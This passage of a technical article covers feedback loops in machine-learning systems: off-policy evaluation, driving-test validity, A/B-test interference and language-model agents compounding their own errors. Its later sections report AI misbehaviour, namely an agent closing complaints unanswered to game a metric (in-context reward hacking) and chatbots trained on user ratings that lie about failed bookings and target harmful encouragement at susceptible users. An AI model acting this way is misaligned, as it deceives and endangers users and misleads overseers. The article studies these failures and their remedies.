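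Logs are more useful if the old policy acted partly at random. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, trained small language models on simulated logs that recorded only whether the chosen option was right. The policy that produced the logs picked an option uniformly at random 10% of the time and otherwise sampled one from the starting model's probabilities. In the main log, 58% of the 2,593 recorded failures were on options other than the one the model rated most probable. A policy that always chose the most probable option would not have recorded those failures on other options.

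### Actions the old version never took

*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) points out that if the old policy never took an action, its logs contain no information about what that action would have achieved. The weighted estimate may not reveal this gap. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that the estimate is zero when the logs contain only actions the new policy would never take. An outcome model will still produce a number for an untried action, but only by extrapolating from other actions.

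*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) uses the term "full support" to mean that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Without full support, an analyst can still estimate a range for the new policy's success rate, as a lender can for repayment when it doesn't know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If a new policy would take untried actions in 10% of cases and succeed in 80% of the rest, its overall success rate is between 72%, if all the untried actions fail, and 82%, if they all succeed.

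A few deliberately chosen trials can narrow that range. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) choose trials so that the logs and trials together resemble what the new policy would do. Suppose the new policy would take the untried action 10% of the time, and an operator has 900 logs without that action and can run 100 trials. Running the new policy in every trial would produce the action only about ten times. Using all 100 trials on the action would make it 10% of the combined dataset, matching the new policy. By their formula, the upper limit on the mean squared error is 1.8 times as large with the first plan as with the second.

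Real trials are less flexible, because a test car can't try a difficult junction without driving to it. Li and colleagues' method accounts for this and improved estimates in simulations and in a study using driving logs from Waymo, the robotaxi company.

All these methods assume that the same action in the same situation has the same effect under either version. Feedback can break this assumption. If thieves change their tactics in response to a new payment filter, reweighting last year's payments will not show that change.

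### Why long tasks are harder

When an AI agent completes a task in ten steps, the weights of its ten decisions multiply. Suppose the old policy took the new policy's action half the time at each step. Then only one log in 1,024 matches the new policy at every step, and it carries a weight of 1,024. An operator with 10,000 logs has about ten that match. If half of such tasks succeed, the standard error of the estimated success rate is about 23 percentage points. With 20 steps, only about one log in a million matches.

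A useful check is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example it is 10, although the operator has 10,000 logs. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) reports the effective sample size when evaluating treatment policies on records of clinicians' decisions, to avoid choosing a policy whose estimated benefit is mostly due to chance.

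In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), where the old and new policies are more alike, the variance is 2.8 after four steps, 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64. Adding an outcome model to make the estimate doubly robust doesn't remove the problem. Jiang and Xie (2025) say in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that such estimates need data on a similar scale. On simulated robot tasks of up to 1,000 steps, *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) found both kinds of estimate unreliable.

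Some long tasks have a structure that avoids this problem. Jiang and Xie imagine a system that is always in the same state and has two possible actions. The old policy chose between them at random, and the new policy always takes the same one. In 10,000 ten-step tasks, the old policy took that action in about 50,000 steps, which is plenty to measure its effect. Matching whole sequences discards almost all of these steps. An analyst can instead compare how often each policy reaches each combination of state and action, which gives the new policy's action a weight of only 2 at every step.

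This works if the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. Kallus and Uehara showed that if the environment's rules also stay the same, an analyst can evaluate a very different policy from a single long record (*Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2019). If the rules change, the analyst can evaluate only policies close to the old one. Both conditions are doubtful in a feedback loop. A user who remembers bad advice from last week may react differently to the same answer today, and few logs record what users remember.

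### Driving tests on recordings and in simulators

An open-loop test of a driving system compares the system's plan with a recording. In a closed-loop test, the system drives a simulated vehicle step by step, so each action changes the input the system receives next. The other traffic may follow a recording or react to the vehicle.

The traditional open-loop measure is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this error with published results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with reactive traffic on 220 short routes. Of seven systems, the one with the smallest displacement error drove second worst. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, where −1 would mean smaller errors always go with better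 driving, but the correlation calculated from its table is −0.14. With seven systems, neither value differs reliably from zero.

Some open-loop scores predict driving performance much better than others. NAVSIM plays out a system's plan for the next four seconds among recorded traffic and scores it on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Across eight systems, NAVSIM scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive driving scores. The most cautious system, SafeDrive, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Progress along the route predicted driving scores better (0.83) than avoiding collisions did (0.45), partly because all eight systems were already good at avoiding collisions.

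Wang and colleagues blame SafeDrive's drop on penalties for slow driving. This explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the scoring rules used in this comparison count slow driving separately. A system's driving score can also change by about five points from one run to the next, so some of the differences in rank may be due to chance. Eight systems are enough to show that NAVSIM's score is informative, but not that it can be used to choose between two close competitors.

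As in trading, replay leaves out other people's reactions, such as a driver who brakes or swerves when the vehicle cuts in. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 training checkpoints of each of two versions of one driving model. Checkpoints with better collision scores in replay tended to do worse in closed-loop driving, and the paper suggests unresponsive traffic may be the reason. Replay can therefore be a poor way to choose between checkpoints, even of the same model.

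Errors can also build up over a longer drive. A system that drives slightly too slowly loses little ground in four seconds, but over several minutes it may miss a green light and fall far behind. In line with this, *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) found that errors in the whole resulting path tracked closed-loop success better than errors in individual steering or acceleration commands.

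In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested models that predict how other road users will move. They connected each model to a planner, which chooses the vehicle's path, and ran 50 difficult 15-second scenes. One model, with 86% fewer parameters than its full-size version, ranked fifth on prediction accuracy. But with the more sophisticated planner, it had the best driving score of any learned model, 0.850 compared with 0.818 for the full-size version. It collided in one scene and the full-size version in four, too few collisions to establish that the smaller model is safer. With the simpler planner, the two models had equal driving scores and the smaller one collided more often.

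The other traffic in these scenes was prerecorded, so the experiment shows how the vehicle's own actions affect its later inputs but not how other drivers respond. It still shows that a predictor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a vehicle will drive with it.

Developers also use tests that fall between replay and full simulation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) scores two plans in sequence and reports that the results correlate strongly with closed-loop scores. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the second version of NAVSIM works this way, using an artificial view of the road that depends on the first plan. Such a test can show whether a system recovers from a small mistake, but not what happens after several minutes.

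### Why live trials can also mislead

A live trial assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares the results. This works if one user's result doesn't depend on which version other users have. Statisticians call such dependence interference. The trial on Weixin Channels, in which a harmful change looked beneficial, is an example.

Versions tested side by side can interfere with each other through prices and competition. Suppose a rental site raises its fee on half of its listings, and each half previously had 100 bookings. Twelve guests leave the more expensive half. Ten of them book in the other half and two stay home. The trial then shows 88 bookings against 110, an apparent fall of 20%. If the site raised every fee, guests would have no cheaper half to switch to, and the fall might be only about 2%. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*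 (2020) describes experiments at Airbnb designed to measure this kind of error. Researchers randomized individual listings in one part of the market and whole clusters of listings in another so they could compare the two estimates.

Versions can also interfere with each other through shared training data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They simulated 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 periods, with ten new items in each period, and tested four recommendation algorithms in pairs. When both algorithms learned from everyone's data, the trial overstated the rate at which users chose items by nearly a factor of ten in the worst cases. One of the four algorithms knew every user's tastes and another recommended at random, so the size of the error is a poor guide to its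 size in commercial systems.

They also studied a field trial on a large recommender, where the new version promoted recently published content in some countries. In countries that kept the old version, users watched more new content if their tastes overlapped with those of users in countries with the new version, probably because the old version learned from those users' viewing. Because this is a correlation between countries, it supports that explanation but doesn't measure the effect precisely.

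Shared data can even reverse the result of a trial. Suppose 60% of users click on one item and 50% on another, but unlucky early clicks make the better item look worse. Version A always shows the item with the better record, so on its own its click rate stays at 50%. Version B shows the other item 5% of the time, which produces enough data to correct the record and raises its click rate to 59.5%. If they share data, A also switches to the better item and reaches 60%, because it then shows that item every time. The trial shows A ahead by half a point, although B is 9.5 points better when each runs alone.

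Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, proved that this reversal can happen when the worse algorithm explores too little. If it is worse because it explores too much, the trial still picks the right winner on average. They suggest gradually giving more users the version that seems better. If overall results get worse, the trial has probably picked the wrong one. Their proofs cover simple algorithms that choose repeatedly among fixed options, so for a large neural network the check can serve as a warning but isn't guaranteed to be right.

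Another error arises when one version uses information that the other lacks. Suppose version B has data on which visitors are students and shows them a laptop advert, which 10% of them click. Version A lacks this data. If it trains on B's records, it will predict that 10% of all visitors will click and show the advert too widely. In simulations, *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) found that a shared log can make this error persist, while separate logs remove it but leave each version with less data.

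### Keeping the two versions apart

Training each version only on its own users' data prevents either version from learning from the other's data. But with less data, both may perform worse than they would after a full release, and the drop is much larger for a new version with only 5% of users. Brennan and colleagues mention a solution, which is to compare two equally small groups of users and leave everyone else out of the comparison.

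*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between sharing all data across two versions of a model and keeping each version's data separate. It studies online advertising, where a model chooses an advert and bids for the space to show it. Each version is trained on a record from the other only if it would have made a similar choice. In simulation, the two versions chose different adverts in 80% of cases. On a scale where 0 means the same behaviour as a model trained without interference, sharing all data scored 6.61, separate data 0.80, and the best filter 0.51.

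They then tried this with one real advertiser. For two days a reference model ran alone, for two more days it shared traffic with an older one, and for three days five models each handled 20% of requests:

| Training data | Cost per click (local currency) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's own data only | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 |
| All shared data | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 |
| Separate data | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 |
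| Shared data, filtered by bid | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 |
| Shared data, filtered by bid and advert | 24.94 | 10.78 to 131.49 |

The aim was to match the reference, so a lower cost isn't better. Sharing data appears to halve the measured cost, but the ranges overlap and the reference learned from different days. The result is weak evidence about the size of the bias or which filter works best, but it suggests that separating the data may not be enough when there is little of it.

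Assigning whole regions also limits interference, and a simple formula shows how much precision it costs. If a trial has *N* users in equal regions of *m* users, and a share *r* of the variation in results is between regions, it is about as informative as an ordinary trial with

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

users. With a million users in 20 regions and *r* at 1%, that is only about 2,000 users. In Brennan and colleagues' simulation, assigning clusters of similar users reduced bias less than separating the data did, but it avoided the new error that comes from training on less data.

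Brennan and colleagues also tested splitting both the users and the items they can see. This reduced bias the most in their main comparison, but each version had fewer items to recommend, which can also distort the result.

An operator can also switch everyone between versions, for example every day. Everyone then uses the same version at any given time, but a four-week test provides only 28 days to compare. Effects also carry over, as when a user sees a product under one version and buys it the next day under the other. Switching therefore works better for testing delivery prices, whose effects appear and fade within hours, than for testing a fraud filter, since frauds come to light months later.

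### An order of use

Each of the following steps exposes the outside world to more risk than the one before, so a serious fault found early costs less.

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Old logs | Likely results of actions the old version sometimes took | Results of untried actions, and reactions to the new version |
| Reactive simulator | How errors build up over many steps | Whether real people react like the simulated ones |
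| Shadow running | Faults on live data, and where the versions disagree | What the new version's own actions would cause |
| Limited release | Real outcomes and quick reactions | Slow reactions, and those that need a large scale |
| Held-back group | Long-run differences from the old version | Changes that affect both groups equally |

In shadow running, the new version receives live data and records its decisions, but only the old version acts. Suppose a bank runs a new payment filter this way on a million payments. The new filter would block 20,000 payments that the old one accepts. The bank will learn how those turn out, so it can measure the new filter's extra false rejections. The new filter would also accept 10,000 payments that the old one blocks. Shadow running can't measure the extra false acceptances among these, so the bank would need to let a random sample of them through.

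For tasks with many steps, shadow running becomes less informative after the two versions first disagree, because the next input results from the old version's action. If the versions have an independent 90% chance of agreeing at each step, they agree on every step in only about 35% of ten-step tasks. For a trading system, shadow running shows whether the new version's forecasts are right when it places no orders, but not how far its orders would move the price.

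A limited release produces real reactions, but it can make a dangerous loop look harmless. Suppose all versions train on the same pooled data, and the data that the new version doesn't influence stays fixed. For a model that predicts an average, the loop gain is then proportional to the share of data the new version influences. A loop with a gain of 1.2 at full release has a gain of 0.12 at a tenth of traffic, and its gain passes 1 at about 83%. The operator should therefore measure the gain at several stages and estimate its value at full release, instead of waiting for a visible problem.

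After full release, the operator can leave a small random group on the old version. If that group gets 10,000 payments a month and 0.30% are fraudulent, the standard error of its monthly fraud rate is about 0.055 percentage points. A true improvement of 0.05 points would be too small to detect after one month, but over a year it would be about three standard errors. The old version shouldn't be trained on the new one's data, or symbiosis bias will distort the comparison. Even with separate data, the comparison misses effects that reach both groups. If the new filter drives thieves to another bank, fraud falls in both groups, and the comparison will understate how much the filter helped.

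## Language-model agents that read their own output and influence their users

A language-model agent can be in a feedback loop during a single task, even if its parameters never change, because what it reads at each step depends partly on what it wrote earlier.

Suppose an agent keeps a small company's accounts and misreads a $90 invoice as $900. The wrong figure stays in its context (the text the model receives at each step), so it ends up in the month's total. The agent also saves a note that this supplier usually charges about $900, and its memory software returns the note when the next invoice arrives. In March the agent opens a spreadsheet it filled in two months earlier, and nothing in the file shows that the total is its own mistake. To remove the error, someone would have to clear the context, delete the note and correct the spreadsheet.

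### Mistakes that stay in the context

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this problem with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time when it didn't write out its reasoning.

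If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability *p*, its chance of completing *t* turns is *p*ᵗ, which falls to one half after

ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

turns. That is 69 turns at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. To fail half the time by turn 15, a model would need a constant accuracy of only about 95.5%, well below what the larger models achieved on their first turn. Their accuracy must therefore have fallen as the task went on.

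To separate the effect of past errors from that of context length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't count twice. When every earlier answer was correct, any remaining drop in accuracy came from the length of the context. At the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect after a correct history, but they also got worse with more errors. Because the researchers set the error rate themselves, this is strong evidence that past errors cause new ones.

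The loop gain here is how many percentage points the error rate rises for each extra percentage point of errors in the history. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 2% of turns when its history contains no errors. Its error rate would climb to 2/(1 − 0.5), or 4%, with a loop gain of 0.5, and to 20% with a gain of 0.9. Sinha and colleagues didn't estimate a loop gain, and the real relationship may not be linear.

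Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task rather than continue the text in the most likely way. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers.

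The effect depends on the task as well as the model. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could maintain a written counter when each turn only added 1, but not the running total, which required a lookup and two-digit addition. Sinha and colleagues also report that models repeat their errors in more realistic agent tests, including online shopping and household tasks described in text.

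Some newer commercial models are also affected by their own earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on spatial reasoning problems, with 50 attempts at each problem. It compared each model's accuracy on a problem in a clean context with its accuracy after two wrong answers of its own. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low correlation means that a model's accuracy on a problem in a clean context was a poor predictor of its accuracy once the context contained errors. But the correlations don't show how far accuracy fell, since a model that got equally worse on every problem would still have a correlation of 1.

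The simplest remedy is to start with a fresh context. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced the effect in models that answer directly, while asking models to check their own answers only partly solved it. An accounting agent could carry forward only the current total and the list of unpaid invoices. But if the total is already wrong, the agent keeps the error and loses the steps that would have revealed it, so software should recompute the total from the original invoices before clearing the context. Without the earlier turns, the agent may also repeat an approach that has already failed.

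The same caution applies when an agent decides whether its own work is finished. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that an agent can satisfy its own judgment of its work without improving the real result. A coding agent that reports "all bugs fixed" at the end of each round will read that report at the start of the next. Running the program's tests takes more work than asking the agent, but the result doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about itself.

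### Actions that come back as observations

An agent can also adjust its behaviour while it works, based on the results of its actions. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the agent checks that number every hour. It begins by answering complaints. When it closes a few without answering them, the number falls faster, so it starts closing more of them that way. By evening the number has fallen from 200 to 50, but 120 customers never received a reply.

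Pan and colleagues (2024) called this in-context reward hacking. *LCO* (2026) builds on their work and defines the term using two scores, helpfulness and safety. In-context reward hacking occurs when an agent's helpfulness score is higher after several rounds than after the first, but its safety score is lower. A test of only the agent's first action will miss it.

*LCO* proposes penalizing side effects at every step. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for closing a complaint and loses 2 for leaving the customer without an answer. It scores −1 if it closes the complaint without answering and 1 if it answers first. The penalty works only for side effects that someone thought to measure, so the agent could still send every customer the same useless reply and score 1 each time.

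### Flawed experiences in memory

Many agents store completed tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for new tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another predicted the path a car should take, and the third classified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 to 180 examples in memory and carried out 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

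The researchers compared four rules for what to store. The figures are the percentage of tasks each agent got right:

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every completed task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

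Xiong and colleagues found that two of the three agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, while the third performed almost the same. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output. An agent with a large memory finds close matches more often, so it follows its earlier work more closely, whether that work was good or bad.

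They also repeated the driving test with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately, which shows that the errors in memory had been lowering it. When everything was stored, the gap between the two versions widened as the agent completed more tasks, as expected if copied errors go back into memory and cause more errors.

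The rule in the last row worked best but is the hardest to use. The researchers already knew the correct answers, so they could simulate a perfect human reviewer. A hospital would have to pay someone to check each answer. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, but it made the driving agent perform worse than it did with a fixed memory.

Deleting old records also depends on good judgement. Xiong and colleagues deleted any record that had often served as an example but had led to poor results on average. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged results against the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them. With accurate judgements, deleting both these records and rarely used ones left the health-records agent with 248 records instead of 1,012 and raised its accuracy from 38.9% to 42.9%.

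### Lessons that outlive their evidence

Some agents store general lessons, either alongside the tasks themselves or in place of them. After one failed search, an agent might write "the search tool is unreliable" and avoid the tool from then on. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that deleting such a lesson may not be enough, because the agent's records still contain weeks of work in which it avoided the tool. It may draw the same conclusion when it next looks for lessons in those records.

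The researchers tested this on the newer models Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. The agents did simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments over ten rounds, and the researchers measured success on tasks that the agents hadn't practised. Agents that stored only records of past tasks succeeded 53.5% of the time on average, compared with 49.0% for those that stored only lessons and 49.3% for those that stored both. The best design, at 59.9%, stored records and wrote new guidance for each task when needed, then discarded it. It also needed the fewest model calls per task on average, partly because it sometimes used the records directly.

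The best design chose between different ways of using its records, so the averages don't isolate the effect of discarding guidance. A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent kept its guidance for later tasks:

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
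| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is good evidence that keeping lessons did harm in these tests, although each figure is an average of only three runs. The evidence that deleted errors come back through old records is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that suspect lessons were associated with later suspect lessons, but difficult tasks could produce both. Overall, agents did better with memory than without it. ReAct, a standard agent design without memory between tasks, averages about 41% across the same nine combinations of model and task.

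### Standing instructions

Coding agents often read a file of instructions, such as AGENTS.md, at the start of every session. A typical line might be "run the tests after every edit". Some companies have another language model read the record of each session and propose new instructions, so an agent's past behaviour shapes what it reads in later sessions. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) cites a study of 1,867 software projects in which these instruction files more than doubled in length over their lifetimes.

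Liu and colleagues describe the value of a file *S* as

*R*(*S*) = Σ *wᵢqᵢ*(*S*) − *κC*(*S*)

Here *wᵢ* is what instruction *i* would be worth per session if the agent always followed it, and *qᵢ*(*S*) is the probability that the agent follows it when the file is *S*. *C*(*S*) is the file's length in tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and *κ* is the penalty for each token. They assume that adding an instruction never makes the agent follow the others more often.

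A limit on how many instructions an agent can follow also limits how long a useful file can be. In one example, the best instruction is worth 10,000 tokens per session, and the agent follows three instructions on average, however many it receives. The file can then be worth at most 30,000 tokens per session, so any file longer than that uses more tokens than it is worth. This limit stays the same even if the list of possible instructions keeps growing.

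Choosing instructions for the file is difficult because the session records have selective labels. For an instruction already in the file, a reviewer can see whether the agent followed it and sometimes whether that caused harm. But the records don't show what an absent instruction would have done, so the reviewer learns about it only if something goes wrong and the missing instruction is recognizably the reason. People may never notice the lack of a rule that would have saved ten minutes in every session, because no session visibly fails without it.

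Deleting the instructions that an agent ignores can make its instruction file worse. Suppose the agent follows "check for an existing function before writing a new one" in only 30% of relevant sessions, but saves an hour each time it does. It follows "always use conda" in 95% of relevant sessions, but the project uses a different tool, so the instruction only causes errors. A curator who looks only at how often the agent follows each instruction will delete the useful one and keep the harmful one. Liu and colleagues prove that no amount of such data can solve this problem, because it contains no information about an instruction's value.

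A curator can get the missing evidence by leaving an instruction out of randomly chosen sessions, much as a payment company lets through some payments it would normally reject. If the agent succeeds in 80% of sessions with the instruction and 75% without it, a test that omits it from half the sessions needs about 2,200 sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Omitting it from only 10% of sessions disrupts less work, but the test then needs about 6,400. A small team may never have enough sessions to test a minor instruction this way.

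Limits on human review slow things down further. Liu and colleagues analyse a method that tries candidate instructions in small batches and keeps the best set. If a reviewer approves ten changes a week, the method can remove five instructions and add five others, so trying 200 candidates takes at least 40 weeks. They also show that, under certain conditions on costs and error rates, it is best to add an instruction only after reviewers notice the same gap twice within a set period. A single report is too likely to be a false alarm, and waiting for a third does more harm than good.

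One study tested the effect of file length using 3,200 items from real instruction files, most of which a model had rewritten as rules about wording that software could check. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did 60 writing tasks with files of different lengths. With 200 instructions loaded, Haiku followed an average of 5.0 relevant instructions and Sonnet followed 23.8, after a correction for chance matches. With all 3,200 loaded, the averages fell to 0.6 for Haiku and 4.0 for Sonnet. When the penalty for including an instruction of typical length was a tenth of the value of following one, the best files for the largest pool contained 10 instructions for Haiku and 40 for Sonnet.

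The experiment measured compliance with wording rules, not the quality of the work. Liu and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies that found no drop in compliance as real files grew within the ranges tested. A team with a 20-line file therefore has more reason to worry about missing instructions than about the file's length.

### When changing the environment raises the score

Some systems have an incentive to change their environment because doing so makes their objective easier to achieve. A news recommender, for example, can score better by making its readers more predictable. An agent that repeats its own mistakes has no such incentive, because it gains nothing from the feedback loop.

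Krueger and colleagues separate three conditions. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* if the training method would find that behaviour, given enough data and a large enough model. It is *pursued* if the trained system behaves that way. A feedback loop therefore doesn't show that a system is trying to influence anyone. For example, a recommender might drive away unpredictable readers only because its recommendations are bad.

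Krueger and colleagues built a simple test in which an agent plays repeatedly against its own past. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 points and raises its next reward by 1 point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. They trained the agents to maximize only the immediate reward, so the agents should have learned to defect. Ordinary training did produce agents that defected.

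Population-based training often produced cooperation instead. This method trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents that happened to cooperate in earlier rounds had higher rewards when the method compared them, so it copied them. The reward had not changed, but the selection step favoured agents whose actions raised their own later rewards.

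Q-learning, a standard method, also failed in three of five runs, with agents cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, even though it used no selection and counted only immediate rewards. It keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. When the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns 0.5, so the estimate for defecting slowly rises until the agent switches to defecting. Each defection then follows another one and earns −0.5, so the estimate falls quickly and the agent switches back. The agent spends most of its time cooperating because it attributes the effect of its previous action to its current one. This error can make an agent look as if it is planning ahead when it is not.

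Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that one agent's cooperation benefited another agent. In most versions of the game, this brought cooperation close to its level under ordinary training, though with ten agents and frequent selection cooperation still reached as much as 20%. The method didn't work in their simulated news recommender.

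The recommender also shows how to look for evidence of influence. In the simulation, showing readers an article made them more interested in its subject, and their loyalty depended on what they saw. Every recommender therefore changed its readers, whatever its training method. The useful evidence was that population-based training produced faster changes in the readership and larger changes in readers' interests. Someone who suspects a deployed system of influencing people for gain can similarly train one version that benefits from the influence and another that doesn't, and compare their behaviour.

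### Training on users' approval

Companies can train chatbots on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

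In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users gave good ratings when the chatbot supported their harmful plans, such as drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to encourage these plans, although the original model had almost always behaved safely.

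The researchers then made only 2% of the users in these therapy-like conversations susceptible to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement but gave the rest appropriate advice. It identified the susceptible users from clues in their background descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

A hypothetical example shows why training favours such targeting. Suppose 20% of susceptible users like honest advice and 90% like harmful encouragement, while among other users the figures are 70% and 10%.

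| Policy | Share of good ratings |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 69.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for the susceptible 2% only | 70.4% |

Targeting raises the overall rating by 1.4 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement to a company that watches this average.

Williams and colleagues also tested ways to prevent the problem. Adding standard safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter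 to detect.

The chatbot treated susceptible users differently from others, and the difference matched the ratings each group gave, which is stronger evidence of influence than a feedback loop alone. It doesn't show that the chatbot had a long-term plan, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, they chose situations in which harmful replies would win approval. All the users were simulated, and the researchers admit that some of the ratings were unrealistic. The study therefore shows that this kind of training can produce manipulative behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often commercial chatbots manipulate people.

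OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought that together they had weakened the part of training that kept flattery in check. That explanation fits the simulated results, but the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because several things changed at once. Flattering most users a little is also different from finding and targeting the few who are most easily influenced.

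### Short-horizon training with outside approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, including those that come many steps later. Suppose a sales assistant earns 10 points when a customer buys a laptop. If it falsely tells the customer that only two laptops are left, and the customer makes the purchase three messages later, training gives the lie some credit for the sale.

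*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes training each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. The overseer might give the lie −5 points and an honest answer about the battery +3 points. Neither message earns anything immediately, so training favours the honest answer by 8 points. The sale three messages later doesn't change either score, so training doesn't reward the assistant for a long strategy that the overseer wouldn't recognize or approve.

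The main drawback is that the assistant can't learn from long-term success that the overseer failed to predict. If an unusual question helps customers choose the right laptop, training will favour it only if the overseer sees its value in advance. Someone also has to provide all these judgements. Using another model as the overseer is cheaper, but the assistant could learn to write messages that this model wrongly approves.

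*MONA* is meant to prevent multi-step strategies and relies on other safeguards against those that are rewarded immediately. It would therefore do little about Williams and colleagues' one-turn therapy conversations if the user's rating remained the immediate reward. The developer would have to replace that rating with the overseer's judgement or give the judgement more weight than the rating.

Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that training every version with short-horizon rewards may not be enough if a company then releases whichever version keeps the most customers over six months. That choice works like the selection step in population-based training and can favour long-term influence again. The company should apply the short-horizon restriction when choosing between versions as well as when training them.

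### Scoring forecasts so that influence does not pay

Like the optimal model in the coin example, a forecaster can improve its score by making an event more certain. Suppose a system publishes the probability *q* that a bank will fail this month. Customers who read a high forecast withdraw their money, so the true probability of failure is 0.15 + 0.8*q*. The system receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. If *p* is the true probability, the expected penalty is

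(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

When the forecast has no influence, the second term is fixed and the system does best by reporting *p*. But here the forecast affects both terms:

| Published forecast | Probability that the bank fails | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0.150 |
| 15% | 27% | 0.212 |
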